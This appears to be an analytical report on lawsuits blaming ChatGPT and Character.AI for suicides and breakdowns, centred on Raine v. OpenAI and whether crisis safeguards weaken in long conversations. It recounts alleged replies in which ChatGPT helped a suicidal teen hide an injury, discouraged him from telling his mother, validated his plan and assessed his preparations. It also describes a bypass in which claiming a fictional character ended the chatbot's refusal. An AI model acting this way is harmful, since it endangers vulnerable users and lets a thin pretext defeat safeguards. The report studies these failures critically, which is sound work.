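# Lawsuits and case records as evidence that chatbot safety fails in long conversations

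## The lawsuits and the question they are asked to answer

Since October 2024, families, individual users and state governments have sued OpenAI and Character.AI in American courts, blaming their chatbots for suicides, killings and mental breakdowns. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Character.AI's app lets people talk with invented characters. Many of the suits describe a person who used the chatbot heavily for weeks or months, and many allege, in wording repeated across filings, that its safeguards weakened over that time. The most important safeguard here is the crisis response, which is whatever the chatbot does when a user signals suicidal thoughts, self-harm or another emergency. A good response usually includes a crisis referral, which points the user to a hotline, an emergency service, a professional or a trusted person.

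In an August 2025 statement to the New York Times, quoted by Semafor, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can "sometimes become less reliable in long interactions". If that holds generally, a chatbot could pass a safety test made of single questions and still be unsafe for the people who use it most. But courts decide liability, so case records are only indirect evidence of whether a chatbot becomes less safe as a conversation grows.

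### How earlier messages reach the model

Every chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. The model retains nothing between replies, so for each new message the surrounding software sends it the developer's standing instructions, which the user normally does not see, followed by the earlier messages from both sides and the new message. When the user writes again, the software adds the model's last reply and the user's new message to this input and submits all of it again.

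The four-hundredth message may make up a quarter of one percent of the conversation the model receives. But every model has a maximum input size, and once a conversation exceeds it, the software has to drop or summarize the oldest parts. In ChatGPT, a new conversation can also include facts about the user from earlier ones, through a feature called saved memory.

A reply can therefore depend on what came before. "I don't see the point any more" might follow two messages about a tax form or three hundred about a bereavement, and the model receives a different input in each case. There are two reasons to expect trouble from the longer history. Developers use example conversations to train a model to give crisis referrals, and if most of those examples are short, the model has had little training on very long conversations. The input also includes the chatbot's own earlier replies, and language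 models tend to continue in the style of the text they receive, so a run of intimate or permissive replies makes another one more likely.

None of this determines whether a model becomes more or less safe as a conversation gets longer. A long history also contains more evidence that the user is in danger, and a well-trained model could respond to that evidence sooner and more firmly. Only measurement can show which effect is stronger in a given model.

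### Length, duration and intensity

The phrase "long use" can mean at least three things. Conversation length is the number of messages exchanged in one conversation before a given chatbot reply. Duration of use is the number of weeks or months a person has used the chatbot, across all conversations. Intensity of use is the number of messages or hours per day.

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot two questions a day for a year and opens a new conversation for each. Her duration of use is long and her intensity is low, and each conversation has only two messages, her question and the reply. Ben first uses a chatbot one Saturday and sends it 300 messages in one conversation. His duration of use is one day, but almost 600 messages precede his last one, counting the chatbot's replies.

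Public accounts of the lawsuits tend to give the period over which someone used the chatbot, but not the length of the conversations. When Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced suits by two users, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, it described manipulation "over the course of several months". The same announcement quotes Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide, as blaming "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months". Neither description gives the number of messages that came before any particular reply, and the few conversations Habib mentions could have been very long or short.

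The claim that safeguards weaken in long conversations describes a length effect, which means that the same version of a model becomes more likely to reply unsafely to the same crisis message from the same user as more messages come before it. An exposure effect can produce more unsafe replies even if the safeguards don't weaken, because some people send more crisis messages than others. If the chance of an unsafe reply stays at 2 percent per crisis message, a person who sends 200 such messages should expect about four unsafe replies, while a person who sends five will probably see none.

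The definition uses a probability because chatbot output is partly random, and the same input can produce a crisis referral on one occasion and none on the next. A single reply is therefore weak evidence about the probability at that point in the conversation, whether *p*(5) or *p*(500). An experimenter would place the same message at several depths, run each version many times and count the results. A real person's chat log contains each message once. By the five-hundredth message, the person's mood, the subject and the kind of request have often changed, and perhaps the model version has too. Each of these is a possible confounder, something that changed along with length and could explain the same result.

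The plaintiffs do not need to separate the two effects, and their filings treat them together. In the petition that eventually led to a joint proceeding in San Francisco Superior Court, their lawyers list features that they say fostered psychological dependency, including persistent memory and "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". The latter phrase alleges that ChatGPT keeps people talking. If true, this would raise exposure whether or not individual replies become riskier as conversations get longer.

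### What each stage of a lawsuit can establish

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff says what happened, which laws the defendant broke and what the court should do about it. The facts in a complaint are allegations that the plaintiff's lawyers selected and nobody has yet tested. The same caution applies to the lawyers' other filings. The petition just mentioned gives the age of one of the dead, Joshua Enneking, as 32 in one place and 26 in another. It also dates the first suit against OpenAI to August 2026, nine months after the petition itself, instead of August 2025. These errors are harmless, but they show how little checking a filed document gets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduced the petition with the warning that it is "a partisan presentation".

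The defendant responds with a formal answer, which is just as partisan as the complaint, admitting or denying the allegations and raising defenses. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, OpenAI blamed the boy's misuse of the platform in its court papers, according to Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*.

A defendant can also ask the judge to end the case early by filing a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer. For most such motions, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so a plaintiff who survives the motion has not yet proved those facts. OpenAI has filed a motion to dismiss in a Florida federal court, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According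 to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

If the case continues, it enters discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. This stage is the most valuable for the question of conversation length because it can produce complete chat logs and a company's internal test results, whereas a complaint offers excerpts. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected the first eight California cases alone to require terabytes of records and sworn testimony from at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

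Most civil cases end before a jury reaches a verdict, and a settlement ends a case with no finding on the facts. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) notes that Character.AI has settled. Even a verdict would decide whether a company is liable, which is a different question from whether its safeguards weaken in long conversations. A jury could hold OpenAI liable because ChatGPT's replies were unsafe from the first message, even if length had no effect. It could also accept that safeguards weakened over a long conversation and still find for the company because something else caused the death.

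### Who has sued whom

The first wrongful-death suit of this kind was filed in October 2024 against Character.AI, its two co-founders and Google. By November 2025, the two law firms behind it had six cases against Character.AI in federal courts. Adam Raine's parents filed the first such suit against OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more followed on one day that November, on behalf of six adults and one teenager; Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven had died by suicide. A month later, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). The suit alleges that ChatGPT intensified the "paranoid delusions" of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself.

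The suits of 2026 are more mixed. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) describes a case about what the chatbot told Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose. Michigan Public (2026) reported seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. They combine a claim that ChatGPT was defective with a claim that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities after flagging the shooter's account. The second claim does not depend on how long the shooter's conversations were.

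The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge in those eight suits is that the company made unfounded claims of safety for products that were harmful. The states also describe the sycophancy of some models, their tendency to flatter and agree, as a means of building dependency. A deception case depends largely on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew, so its internal findings about long conversations could be relevant even where no particular death is at issue.

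| Who sued | Defendants | Filed | Court | Harm alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families, in several suits | Character.AI, its co-founders, Google | From October 2024 | Mostly federal | Deaths and injuries of users |
| Parents of Adam Raine, 16 | OpenAI, Altman | August 26, 2025 | California state | Suicide |
| Families of Zane Shamblin, 23, Amaurie Lacey, 17, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joseph Ceccanti, 48 | OpenAI, Altman | November 6, 2025 | California state | Suicide |
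| Allan Brooks, 48, Hannah Madden, 32, and Jacob Irwin, 30 | OpenAI, Altman | November 6, 2025 | California state | Delusions; for Madden and Irwin also suicidal thoughts |
| Estate of Suzanne Adams, 83 | OpenAI, Microsoft | December 11, 2025 | California state | Killing by her son |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | OpenAI, Altman and others | Before April 2026 | Federal | The same two deaths |
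| Tumbler Ridge families (seven suits) | OpenAI | April 29, 2026 | Federal, San Francisco | School shooting |
| Parents of Samuel Nelson, 19 | OpenAI, Altman | May 12, 2026 | California state | Overdose |
| Florida | OpenAI, Altman | June 1, 2026 | Florida state | Deceptive and unfair practices |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | OpenAI | October 14, 2026 | Each state's own | False claims of safety; misuse of children's data |
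| Family of Mathias Habib, 15; James Gates, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works | OpenAI | October 14, 2026 | California state | Suicide (Habib); psychosis (Hill, Works) |

The table is not exhaustive, and lawyers keep adding to it.

### The coordinated proceeding

Most of the California suits are now before one judge. State law allows this when cases in different courts share important questions of fact or law. In November 2025, the lawyers for seven of the first eight plaintiffs asked for it, arguing that all eight cases involved the same version of the same product, a model called GPT-4o, and harms that arose in or after April 2025. The lawyers had an interest in stressing these similarities because the rule requires them. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank, which represents the Adams estate, opposed it.

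Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition after a hearing on January 30, 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, but the written order of February 3 lists 12: the original eight, the Adams case, and three newer suits under the names DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray. The thirteenth is probably *Knowlton v. OpenAI*. According to a footnote, the lawyers had included it on a spreadsheet emailed to the court but had not shown that they gave proper notice, so Murphy left it for the next judge to consider. He also halted discovery motions and challenges to the complaints until that judge took over. The official title is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431.

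Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court now oversees the cases. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that in August 2026 he appointed four co-lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a steering committee of six, and warned them to work together without undue delay. He manages the evidence-gathering and the legal disputes the cases share. The coordinated cases remain separate and do not have to be tried together, and each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative.

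The proceeding has grown since, but its current size is hard to determine. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), an article on a small local site dated December 1, gives the figure of 33 suits. That is plausible because new suits have arrived steadily, but the figure comes from a single outlet.

A central dispute before Schulman is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside that rule, Focal News reports, while the families say that design choices such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety are product defects. If OpenAI wins this argument, the plaintiffs would have to rely on negligence and show that the company was careless. What OpenAI knew about long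 conversations, and when, would then matter more.

No court appears to have set a trial date or decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths or injuries. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, a report from December 1, 2026, treats the company's legal responsibility as an open question. Plaintiffs have won some rulings, but it is easy to read too much into them. On April 13, 2026, a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let the Soelberg estate's suit go forward. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI had argued that the suit should not proceed because of a separate state court case over the same deaths, and Seeborg disagreed. He did not have to decide what ChatGPT wrote to Soelberg, or whether its replies changed as their conversations went on.

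## Raine v. OpenAI: seven months of crisis responses

Adam Raine used ChatGPT regularly from September 2024 until his death on April 11, 2025, at age 16. His parents' suit against OpenAI covers one user over seven months and dates many of ChatGPT's replies, so it should show any steady weakening of the safeguards. The main public source is Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, filed on October 22, 2025. Their lawyers chose the few dozen messages it quotes from "thousands of chats". OpenAI says the excerpts need more context and has given the court the full transcripts under seal, according to Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

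### From homework to the first attempt

Adam first asked ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry and the rules for teenage drivers. In late fall he wrote that he felt lonely and anxious and had no happiness. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. According to the Raines, it did not suggest that he see a mental health professional.

The first quoted disclosure of suicidal thoughts dates from December. Adam wrote that he never acted on such thoughts, but that when his anxiety was bad it calmed him to know suicide was possible. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone, that he had nothing to be ashamed of, and that many anxious people find it comforting to imagine a way out. The quoted reply contains no crisis referral, and the full reply probably didn't either. The lawyers marked no cut in it, and Matthew Raine stated in *Questions for the Record* (Raine,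 2025), his written answers to two senators, that ChatGPT carried on "rather than urging him to get help".

By January, ChatGPT was discussing methods of suicide with Adam. The Raines say it repeatedly supplied information, "sometimes adding perfunctory crisis resources", and kept answering when he asked for more.

On March 10 he asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal. It answered that he was describing suicidal ideation, the clinical term for persistent thoughts of suicide. He then said he had prepared to kill himself many times without going through with it. ChatGPT called this active ideation and told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. These replies correctly identified the danger and gave him some encouragement to stay alive. Neither reply, as quoted, includes a referral, but the lawyers omitted some of the conversation between the two replies.

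The clearest referrals come next, in a passage that the Raines date only to between March 10 and March 21. Adam said several times that he would kill himself that night. ChatGPT answered each message with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" and then kept talking. The family had no legal reason to mention these suggestions, which makes this account more believable than most of the complaint's descriptions.

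On March 21 Adam asked a general question about methods, and ChatGPT answered it. When he asked a more specific one, ChatGPT at first resisted and gave him crisis resources, but it stopped resisting as soon as he said he was inventing a character.

### Four attempts in two weeks

Early on March 22, Adam told ChatGPT that he had attempted suicide. It reassured him that he was not an idiot, said that he had survived, and then explained technical aspects of the attempt. When he wrote that nobody else knew, ChatGPT thanked him for his trust. In the quoted replies, ChatGPT did not suggest that he tell anyone else or see a doctor.

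Adam reported a second suicide attempt on March 24. ChatGPT wrote that it was sorry, that his pain was valid and that it would stay with him. The lawyers cut some words from the middle of this reply, so it may have included a referral. Adam then asked whether people would notice an injury, and ChatGPT suggested a way to cover it. He later wrote that he had tried to let his mother see the mark and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT told him, "You're not invisible to me."

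The replies of March 27 are harder to classify. After Adam's third attempt, ChatGPT warned him that he could be in grave danger even though he felt fine. The Raines concede that it suggested medical attention but deny that this was meaningful action. A few hours later, he described a difficult talk with his mother, and ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and proposed making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". It also offered to help him work out who might be safest to talk to, but added that they could keep it "just here, just us".

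On April 4 Adam sent ChatGPT photographs of self-inflicted wounds from what the Raines count as his fourth suicide attempt. ChatGPT gave first-aid advice. When he played the injuries down, it discussed his depression instead of insisting on emergency help. He sent another photograph and asked whether he should have the wounds checked, and ChatGPT suggested that he get medical attention.

### The last week

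On April 6 ChatGPT discussed with Adam how different kinds of death would look and praised his plan in literary terms. The next day he called his suicide inevitable and proposed a date for it, and ChatGPT replied that the date made "complete sense".

In another exchange, Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT told him that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. The Raines date this reply to the early hours of April 10 in one passage and to five days before his death in another. The discrepancy hardly matters to their legal case, but it matters more for a timeline of the replies, because so much of the worst material falls within those few days.

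The complaint alleges that ChatGPT helped Adam take alcohol that night without waking his parents. Early on April 11, he sent a photograph of his preparations and asked whether they would work. ChatGPT assessed them technically, offered to help improve them, and said it was there if he had another reason for asking. After he made his purpose clear, it replied that it knew what he was asking, confirmed that the preparations could work, and presented his wish to die as understandable.

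One passage in the complaint ends the quotation there. A later passage quotes a little more of the final exchange, in which ChatGPT made a weak attempt to delay him by asking him to talk before he did anything final. Neither passage includes a hotline or a suggestion that he wake his parents. His mother found him a few hours later.

### A steady decline or an uneven record

The table sorts these exchanges by what ChatGPT did. "None quoted" means the published excerpt contains no referral, though the omitted text may contain one. Advice to get medical attention counts as a referral.

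| Date | Adam's message | Referral | Other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Suicidal thoughts, no plan | None quoted | Neutral, sympathetic |
| March 10 | Suicidal fantasies and past preparations | None quoted | Named the danger |
| Between March 10 and 21 | Intends to die that night | Yes, each time | Kept talking |
| March 21 | Questions about methods | Once, then dropped | Assisted |
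| March 22 | Reports first attempt | None quoted | Sympathized, then gave technical information |
| March 24 | Reports second attempt | None quoted | Sympathized, helped hide an injury |
| March 27 | Reports third attempt | Yes, medical | Warned; hours later discouraged disclosure |
| April 4 | Sends photographs of wounds | Yes, medical | Gave first-aid advice |
| April 6–7 | Describes his plan | None quoted | Validated the plan |
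| April 10 (or 6) | Worries about his parents | None quoted | Offered help with a letter |
| April 11 | Shows his preparations | None quoted | Assisted |

The first two rows have no referrals, four of the next six have one, and the last three have none. If the safeguards had weakened steadily, the referrals would have come early and then thinned out. The record looks uneven and weak from the start, with a bad final week.

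OpenAI's own account fits part of this record. In a blog post of August 26, 2025, which the Raines quote, the company gave the example of ChatGPT correctly pointing to a hotline when a user first mentions intent, and breaking its rules only after many messages. Adam's December message expressed a thought but no intent. When he announced an intention in March, ChatGPT suggested help, but by the last week the quoted replies no longer did. Read this way, the sequence resembles OpenAI's example, but this reading leaves out the replies of December, March 10 and March 22.

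ChatGPT's replies seem to depend more on the kind of message than on the date. It gave medical advice on both March 27 and April 4, when Adam's messages indicated immediate physical danger, and it suggested reaching out when he said he would die that night. When he described his feelings, it mostly offered sympathy without a referral, in December as in April. Lawyers picked these exchanges, and there are only about a dozen, so the pattern could easily disappear in the full transcript. Still, it is one reason to distrust a simple comparison of early replies with late ones, since the mix of messages also changed.

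The best replies to compare for evidence of decline are probably those from March 21 and April 11. Adam asked nearly the same question both times, whether a particular arrangement would work. In March ChatGPT gave him crisis resources and answered only after he offered a fictional excuse, while in April it answered without one. But just before the March exchange, ChatGPT had answered a general question about methods, with no resistance in the quoted text. Its replies therefore differed about as much within that day as they did over three weeks.

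The family's own descriptions also vary. A New York Times article from August 2025, whose text the AI Incident Database reproduces, reported that Matthew Raine "again and again" saw messages in the chats urging Adam to contact a helpline. In *Written Testimony* (Raine, 2025), given to a Senate subcommittee on September 16, he described "cursory hotline resources" that appeared while ChatGPT kept helping. He went further in written answers in October, stating that ChatGPT often gave no referral and that over time the warnings "stopped appearing altogether". This is the family's plainest claim that the crisis responses declined, but he gave no date or count.

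In the amended complaint, from the same week, the Raines accept that safeguards weaken over many messages but call OpenAI's emphasis on this a "distraction". They allege that ChatGPT "often gave no warnings at all, not even in a first exchange". This argument suits their new theory that OpenAI deliberately relaxed its rules on self-harm, most recently in February 2025, because a fault that appears only in long conversations sounds more like an accident. Both statements can be true if warnings were patchy at first and absent at the end. Even so, the plaintiffs in the best-known case about weakening safeguards do not treat conversation length as the main cause.

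The excerpts the Raines quote cannot show a length effect, because the Raines give no message count for any reply and do not specify whether the exchanges of March and April belonged to one conversation or to dozens. Adam had also left saved memory on, which was the default. By the Raines' account, it had stored his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline", so a new conversation could still draw on earlier ones. The closest statement about length is in Raine's written answers: "The more vulnerable he became, the longer the conversations lasted". If so, Adam's condition is a confounder, because his longest conversations took place when he was most ill and his messages were hardest to answer safely.

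### Usage and flags

The complaint's many figures seem more precise than the exchanges it quotes. Adam's use rose steeply, from under an hour a day in December to an average of 3.7 hours a day by March, and sessions often ran past two in the morning. Mental health came up in 67 percent of his conversations.

Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, six times as often. The Raines present the ratio as evidence that ChatGPT pressed the subject on their son, but it may partly reflect how much ChatGPT writes. Tuquero describes a 384-word reply to a message from which she quotes 32 words. If that exchange was typical, ChatGPT mentioned suicide less often per word than Adam did. The 1,275 mentions can also include good replies, because a referral to a suicide hotline normally contains the word.

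OpenAI's moderation software, which is separate from the language model that writes the replies, scores messages and images for categories such as self-harm and violence. According to the Raines, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which fewer than half (181) scored above 50 percent confidence and 23 scored above 90 percent. Fortune (2025) reported the same total from the original complaint in August. The amended complaint does not make clear whether all the flagged messages were Adam's. It also does not make clear whether OpenAI's systems stored these scores at the time or the lawyers produced them later by running the software on his account data.

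The Raines also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April. Two or three a week would put about 11 of the 377 flags in December, leaving about 366 for the 14 weeks from New Year to Adam's death, or about 25 a week on average. A steady climb to just over 20 a week would have produced far fewer. Either the rate peaked well above 20, or the summary of the trend is imprecise.

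A bigger mismatch appears in *News Alert* (2025), the press summary of the amended complaint. It gives chats per day and the share of them with self-harm language for three months. Multiplying the two gives a rough number of such chats:

| Month | Chats per day | Share with self-harm language | Per day | Over the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | "Few dozen" (taken as 36) | 1.6% | 0.6 | 18 |
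| March | 200 | 11% | 22 | 682 |
| April (11 days) | 300 | 17% | 51 | 561 |

The April figure alone exceeds the 377 flags for the whole period, and the March and April figures together are more than three times that number. The rate of 51 a day is 357 a week, compared with "over 20" flags a week.

Some of the gap could come from ambiguity in the word "chats". In different passages, the Raines allege more than 300 chats a day by April, over 300 messages sent on a single day, and more than 650 messages exchanged per day. If a chat is one message from Adam, these figures roughly agree, since 300 messages and as many replies make about 600. But if 300 was his busiest day rather than his average, 561 flags is too high. Even an April average of 200 a day would give about 374 flags, nearly the entire total, leaving almost none for the previous months.

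So the two measures must count different things. A search for certain words would pick up many messages that the moderation software let pass, and the percentages may cover ChatGPT's replies as well as Adam's messages. Both explanations are plausible, but neither side has published the method. Dividing a number from one set by a number from the other would give a meaningless result.

The press summary shows how large an exposure effect could have been. Its "tenfold increase in crisis language" is the rise in the share of chats with self-harm language, from 1.6 to 17 percent. The total number of chats rose about eightfold over the same months, so the daily number with self-harm language rose nearly ninetyfold. If each of those had a constant 2 percent chance of getting an unsafe reply, Adam would have received about one unsafe reply every three months at January's rate and one a day at April's.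 To a parent reading the logs afterward, that would look like a collapse of the safeguards.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's software scored Adam's last photograph at 0 percent for self-harm risk. The Raines stress that OpenAI's systems had months of context by then, including dozens of earlier discussions of the same method. But if the software scored the photograph without that context, it would have missed the same image in the first message of a new account. The language model did have the surrounding text, and in the same exchange it replied that it knew what he was asking.

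### Counting the referrals

OpenAI's main reply, in its formal answer of November 25, 2025, was that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", as Claims Journal (2025) reported. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI also pointed to suicidal thoughts that predated his use of ChatGPT. It added that he had told the chatbot of repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted in his final weeks, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). J. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the family, told Tuquero that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability, given the instructions and encouragement ChatGPT provided at the end.

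On December 27, 2025, The Washington Post published an article based on an analysis of Adam's account that the family's lawyers had supplied. Storyboard18, a news site that summarized the article, puts the total at 74 suicide hotline alerts between December and April. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* gives the same number but calls them warnings against suicide. This total is compatible with OpenAI's count of more than 100, which included suggestions to talk to a trusted person. A few dozen of those without a hotline number would explain the difference. Each side had an incentive to choose the definition that suited it, so it is mildly reassuring that the totals are close.

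A third figure conflicts with the other two. In *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*, Dupré attributes to the lawsuit a claim that ChatGPT used the word "suicide" more than 1,200 times and directed Adam to the 988 crisis line in only 20 percent of those interactions. Twenty percent of 1,275 is 255, more than three times the lawyers' count of hotline alerts. A total of 255 would also have helped OpenAI more than the "more than 100" it reported, and the company had a strong incentive to report the highest total it could support. The 20 percent could be a share of the 377 flagged messages instead, since 74 alerts are 19.6 percent of 377, but that match may be a coincidence.

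The choice of denominator changes the picture completely, even with both referral counts taken at face value:

| Compared with | 74 hotline alerts | 100 referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 213 mentions of suicide by Adam | 35% | 47% |
| 377 flagged messages | 20% | 27% |
| 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | 6% | 8% |

None of these figures is a true referral rate, which would divide by the number of messages in which Adam signaled a crisis. Neither side has published that number. Mentions of suicide are a poor substitute because one message can contain several, and some of Adam's messages signaled danger without using the word.

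The timing of the referrals is also missing, because Storyboard18's total of 74 covers December to April without a monthly split. Suppose the rough monthly figures from the press summary stand in for crisis messages, leaving out December and February, for which it gives none. If ChatGPT gave hotline alerts at a constant rate, about one of the 74 would fall in January, 40 in March and 33 in April. If it gave the same number every month from December to April, about 15, the rate would fall from 15 in 18 messages in January to 15 in 682 in March. The published total fits both patterns, which support opposite conclusions about whether the safeguards weakened.

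Dated referral counts would narrow this down, and the sealed transcripts should contain enough to produce them. But the counts would not show how many replies were safe. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children's online safety, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while the conversation continues does not interrupt harmful engagement. The Raines describe replies that gave crisis resources along with information about methods. OpenAI's total of referrals would include the exchange on March 21, when ChatGPT gave Adam crisis resources and then, after one more message from him, the information it had just withheld.

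## What else changed during the Raine conversations

Unlike comparing Adam with another user, comparing ChatGPT's replies to him in December 2024 with those in April 2025 controls for anything fixed about him, such as his childhood. It does not control for anything that changed over those months. For example, if a company loosens a chatbot's rules in February, a user who starts a new conversation every day will get more unsafe replies from then on, even if no conversation grows long.

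### The rules

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in a document called the Model Spec. The Raines allege that the company weakened its rules on self-harm twice, in May 2024 and on February 12, 2025. The published texts support only part of that allegation.

Raine and Raine quote guidelines from July 2022 that required a refusal, such as "I can't answer that", when a user requested content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. They read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the quoted words are narrower. The words clearly cover a request for methods, but it is less clear that they cover a message like the one Adam sent in December, when he wrote that it calmed him to know suicide was possible.

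OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), a first draft dated May 8, instructed models to give distressed users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". The Raines are right that this favored staying in the conversation. They also allege that engagement became the "primary directive" and the ban on encouraging self-harm a secondary one, but the draft has the opposite order. It makes the ban a rule that users cannot override, while the mental health guidance is a default that they can. It lists a refusal to give advice on suicide as an example of correct behavior.

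The Raines allege that OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of "disallowed content" in February 2025. The earlier May draft had no heading of that name, and its ban on self-harm sat under information hazards. The February text, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), moved the ban to a section on risky situations, where it kept the same wording and carried the highest level of authority. The plaintiffs' side was therefore wrong to say in *News Alert* that OpenAI "downgraded" the ban to an instruction to take care. OpenAI also added an example of a forbidden reply to a question about methods. That reply begins to list the most common methods, much like the answer Adam received on March 21.

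| | July 2022 guidelines, as quoted by the Raines | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with self-harm | Refuse | "Must not encourage or enable" it | Same words |
| Referrals | None mentioned | Encourage users to seek support; give crisis resources "when applicable" | Gently encourage support "when appropriate"; always advise immediate help in imminent danger |
| Leaving the conversation | Short refusal | "Should not" change or quit | "Never" change or quit |

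The February text loosened the referral wording by having the model encourage people to seek support only when appropriate, but it was stricter about imminent danger, when the model always had to advise immediate help. If ChatGPT had followed that text, Adam might have received fewer referrals when he described his feelings, but he should have received one on April 11, and the quoted replies from that night contain none.

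The dates on these documents are also poor evidence of when ChatGPT's behavior changed. In May 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the draft in its current form and intended it as guidance for the people who create training data. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules. The model Adam used in March may have followed the old rules, the new ones or some mixture. A further version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of April 11, came out on the day he died, too late to affect his conversations.

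The May 2024 change came about four months before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly. It could have made the replies worse throughout, but it cannot explain a decline between December and April unless it reached the model very late. The February change came within that period. If it caused the decline, replies to the same message should have become abruptly worse after the change, in both short and long conversations.

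The evidence for such a step is weak. By the Raines' own account, ChatGPT was already discussing methods in January and only sometimes adding crisis resources. They stress that Adam's use rose sharply after February 12, but their monthly figures skip February, so the rise could have begun before the change. They also date the end of automatic refusal to May 2024 in one passage and to February 2025 in another.

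OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that the February revision gave people more freedom to explore ideas while "ensuring that guardrails remain in place". That same month, according to the news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people*, the company also eased its moderation software, which can cut off chats as well as score them. Users had complained that the software blocked discussion of subjects such as sex and violence. It is unclear whether the change affected how the software handled self-harm, but it could have altered what reached Adam even if the language model stayed the same.

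### The model and its memory

Adam's parents blame one model, GPT-4o, but OpenAI kept changing it under the same name. The company's ChatGPT release notes list updates on January 29 and March 27, 2025, the latter being the day Adam reported his third suicide attempt. OpenAI presented the March update mainly as an improvement in creativity, coding and following instructions, and it is unknown whether the update affected crisis responses. Still, the replies of March 21 and April 11 may have come from two different versions of the model.

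OpenAI released its most criticized update on April 25, two weeks after Adam's death, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. The Raines quote the company's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the April 25 update, not the replies Adam received, although earlier versions may well have had a milder form of the same fault. The Decoder reported that the family also accuses OpenAI of originally releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery. If so, the fault was present in both December and April, and would not by itself produce a decline over those months.

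Another plaintiff's account gives some support to the idea that the product changed. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Jacob Irwin's lawyers allege that he used ChatGPT effectively as a tool for two years before it changed "dramatically and without warning" in 2025. If many users noticed a change at the same time, it would be hard to attribute to the length of any one conversation. But a single allegation without an exact date is weak evidence, and Irwin's condition may have changed too.

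Saved memory further complicates the comparison. Its influence could grow without OpenAI changing the feature, because stored facts accumulated as Adam used the chatbot. This effect depends on how long he had been using ChatGPT, so it could change the reply to even the first message of a conversation. The direction of the effect is unclear, because the note of Adam's age gave the model a reason for caution, but the note that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline" may have encouraged intimacy.

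OpenAI also changed the memory feature on April 10, 2025, when it began to let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying subscriber's past conversations, in addition to the saved facts. Adam, who had a paid subscription, died the next morning. No public document shows whether the change had reached his account.

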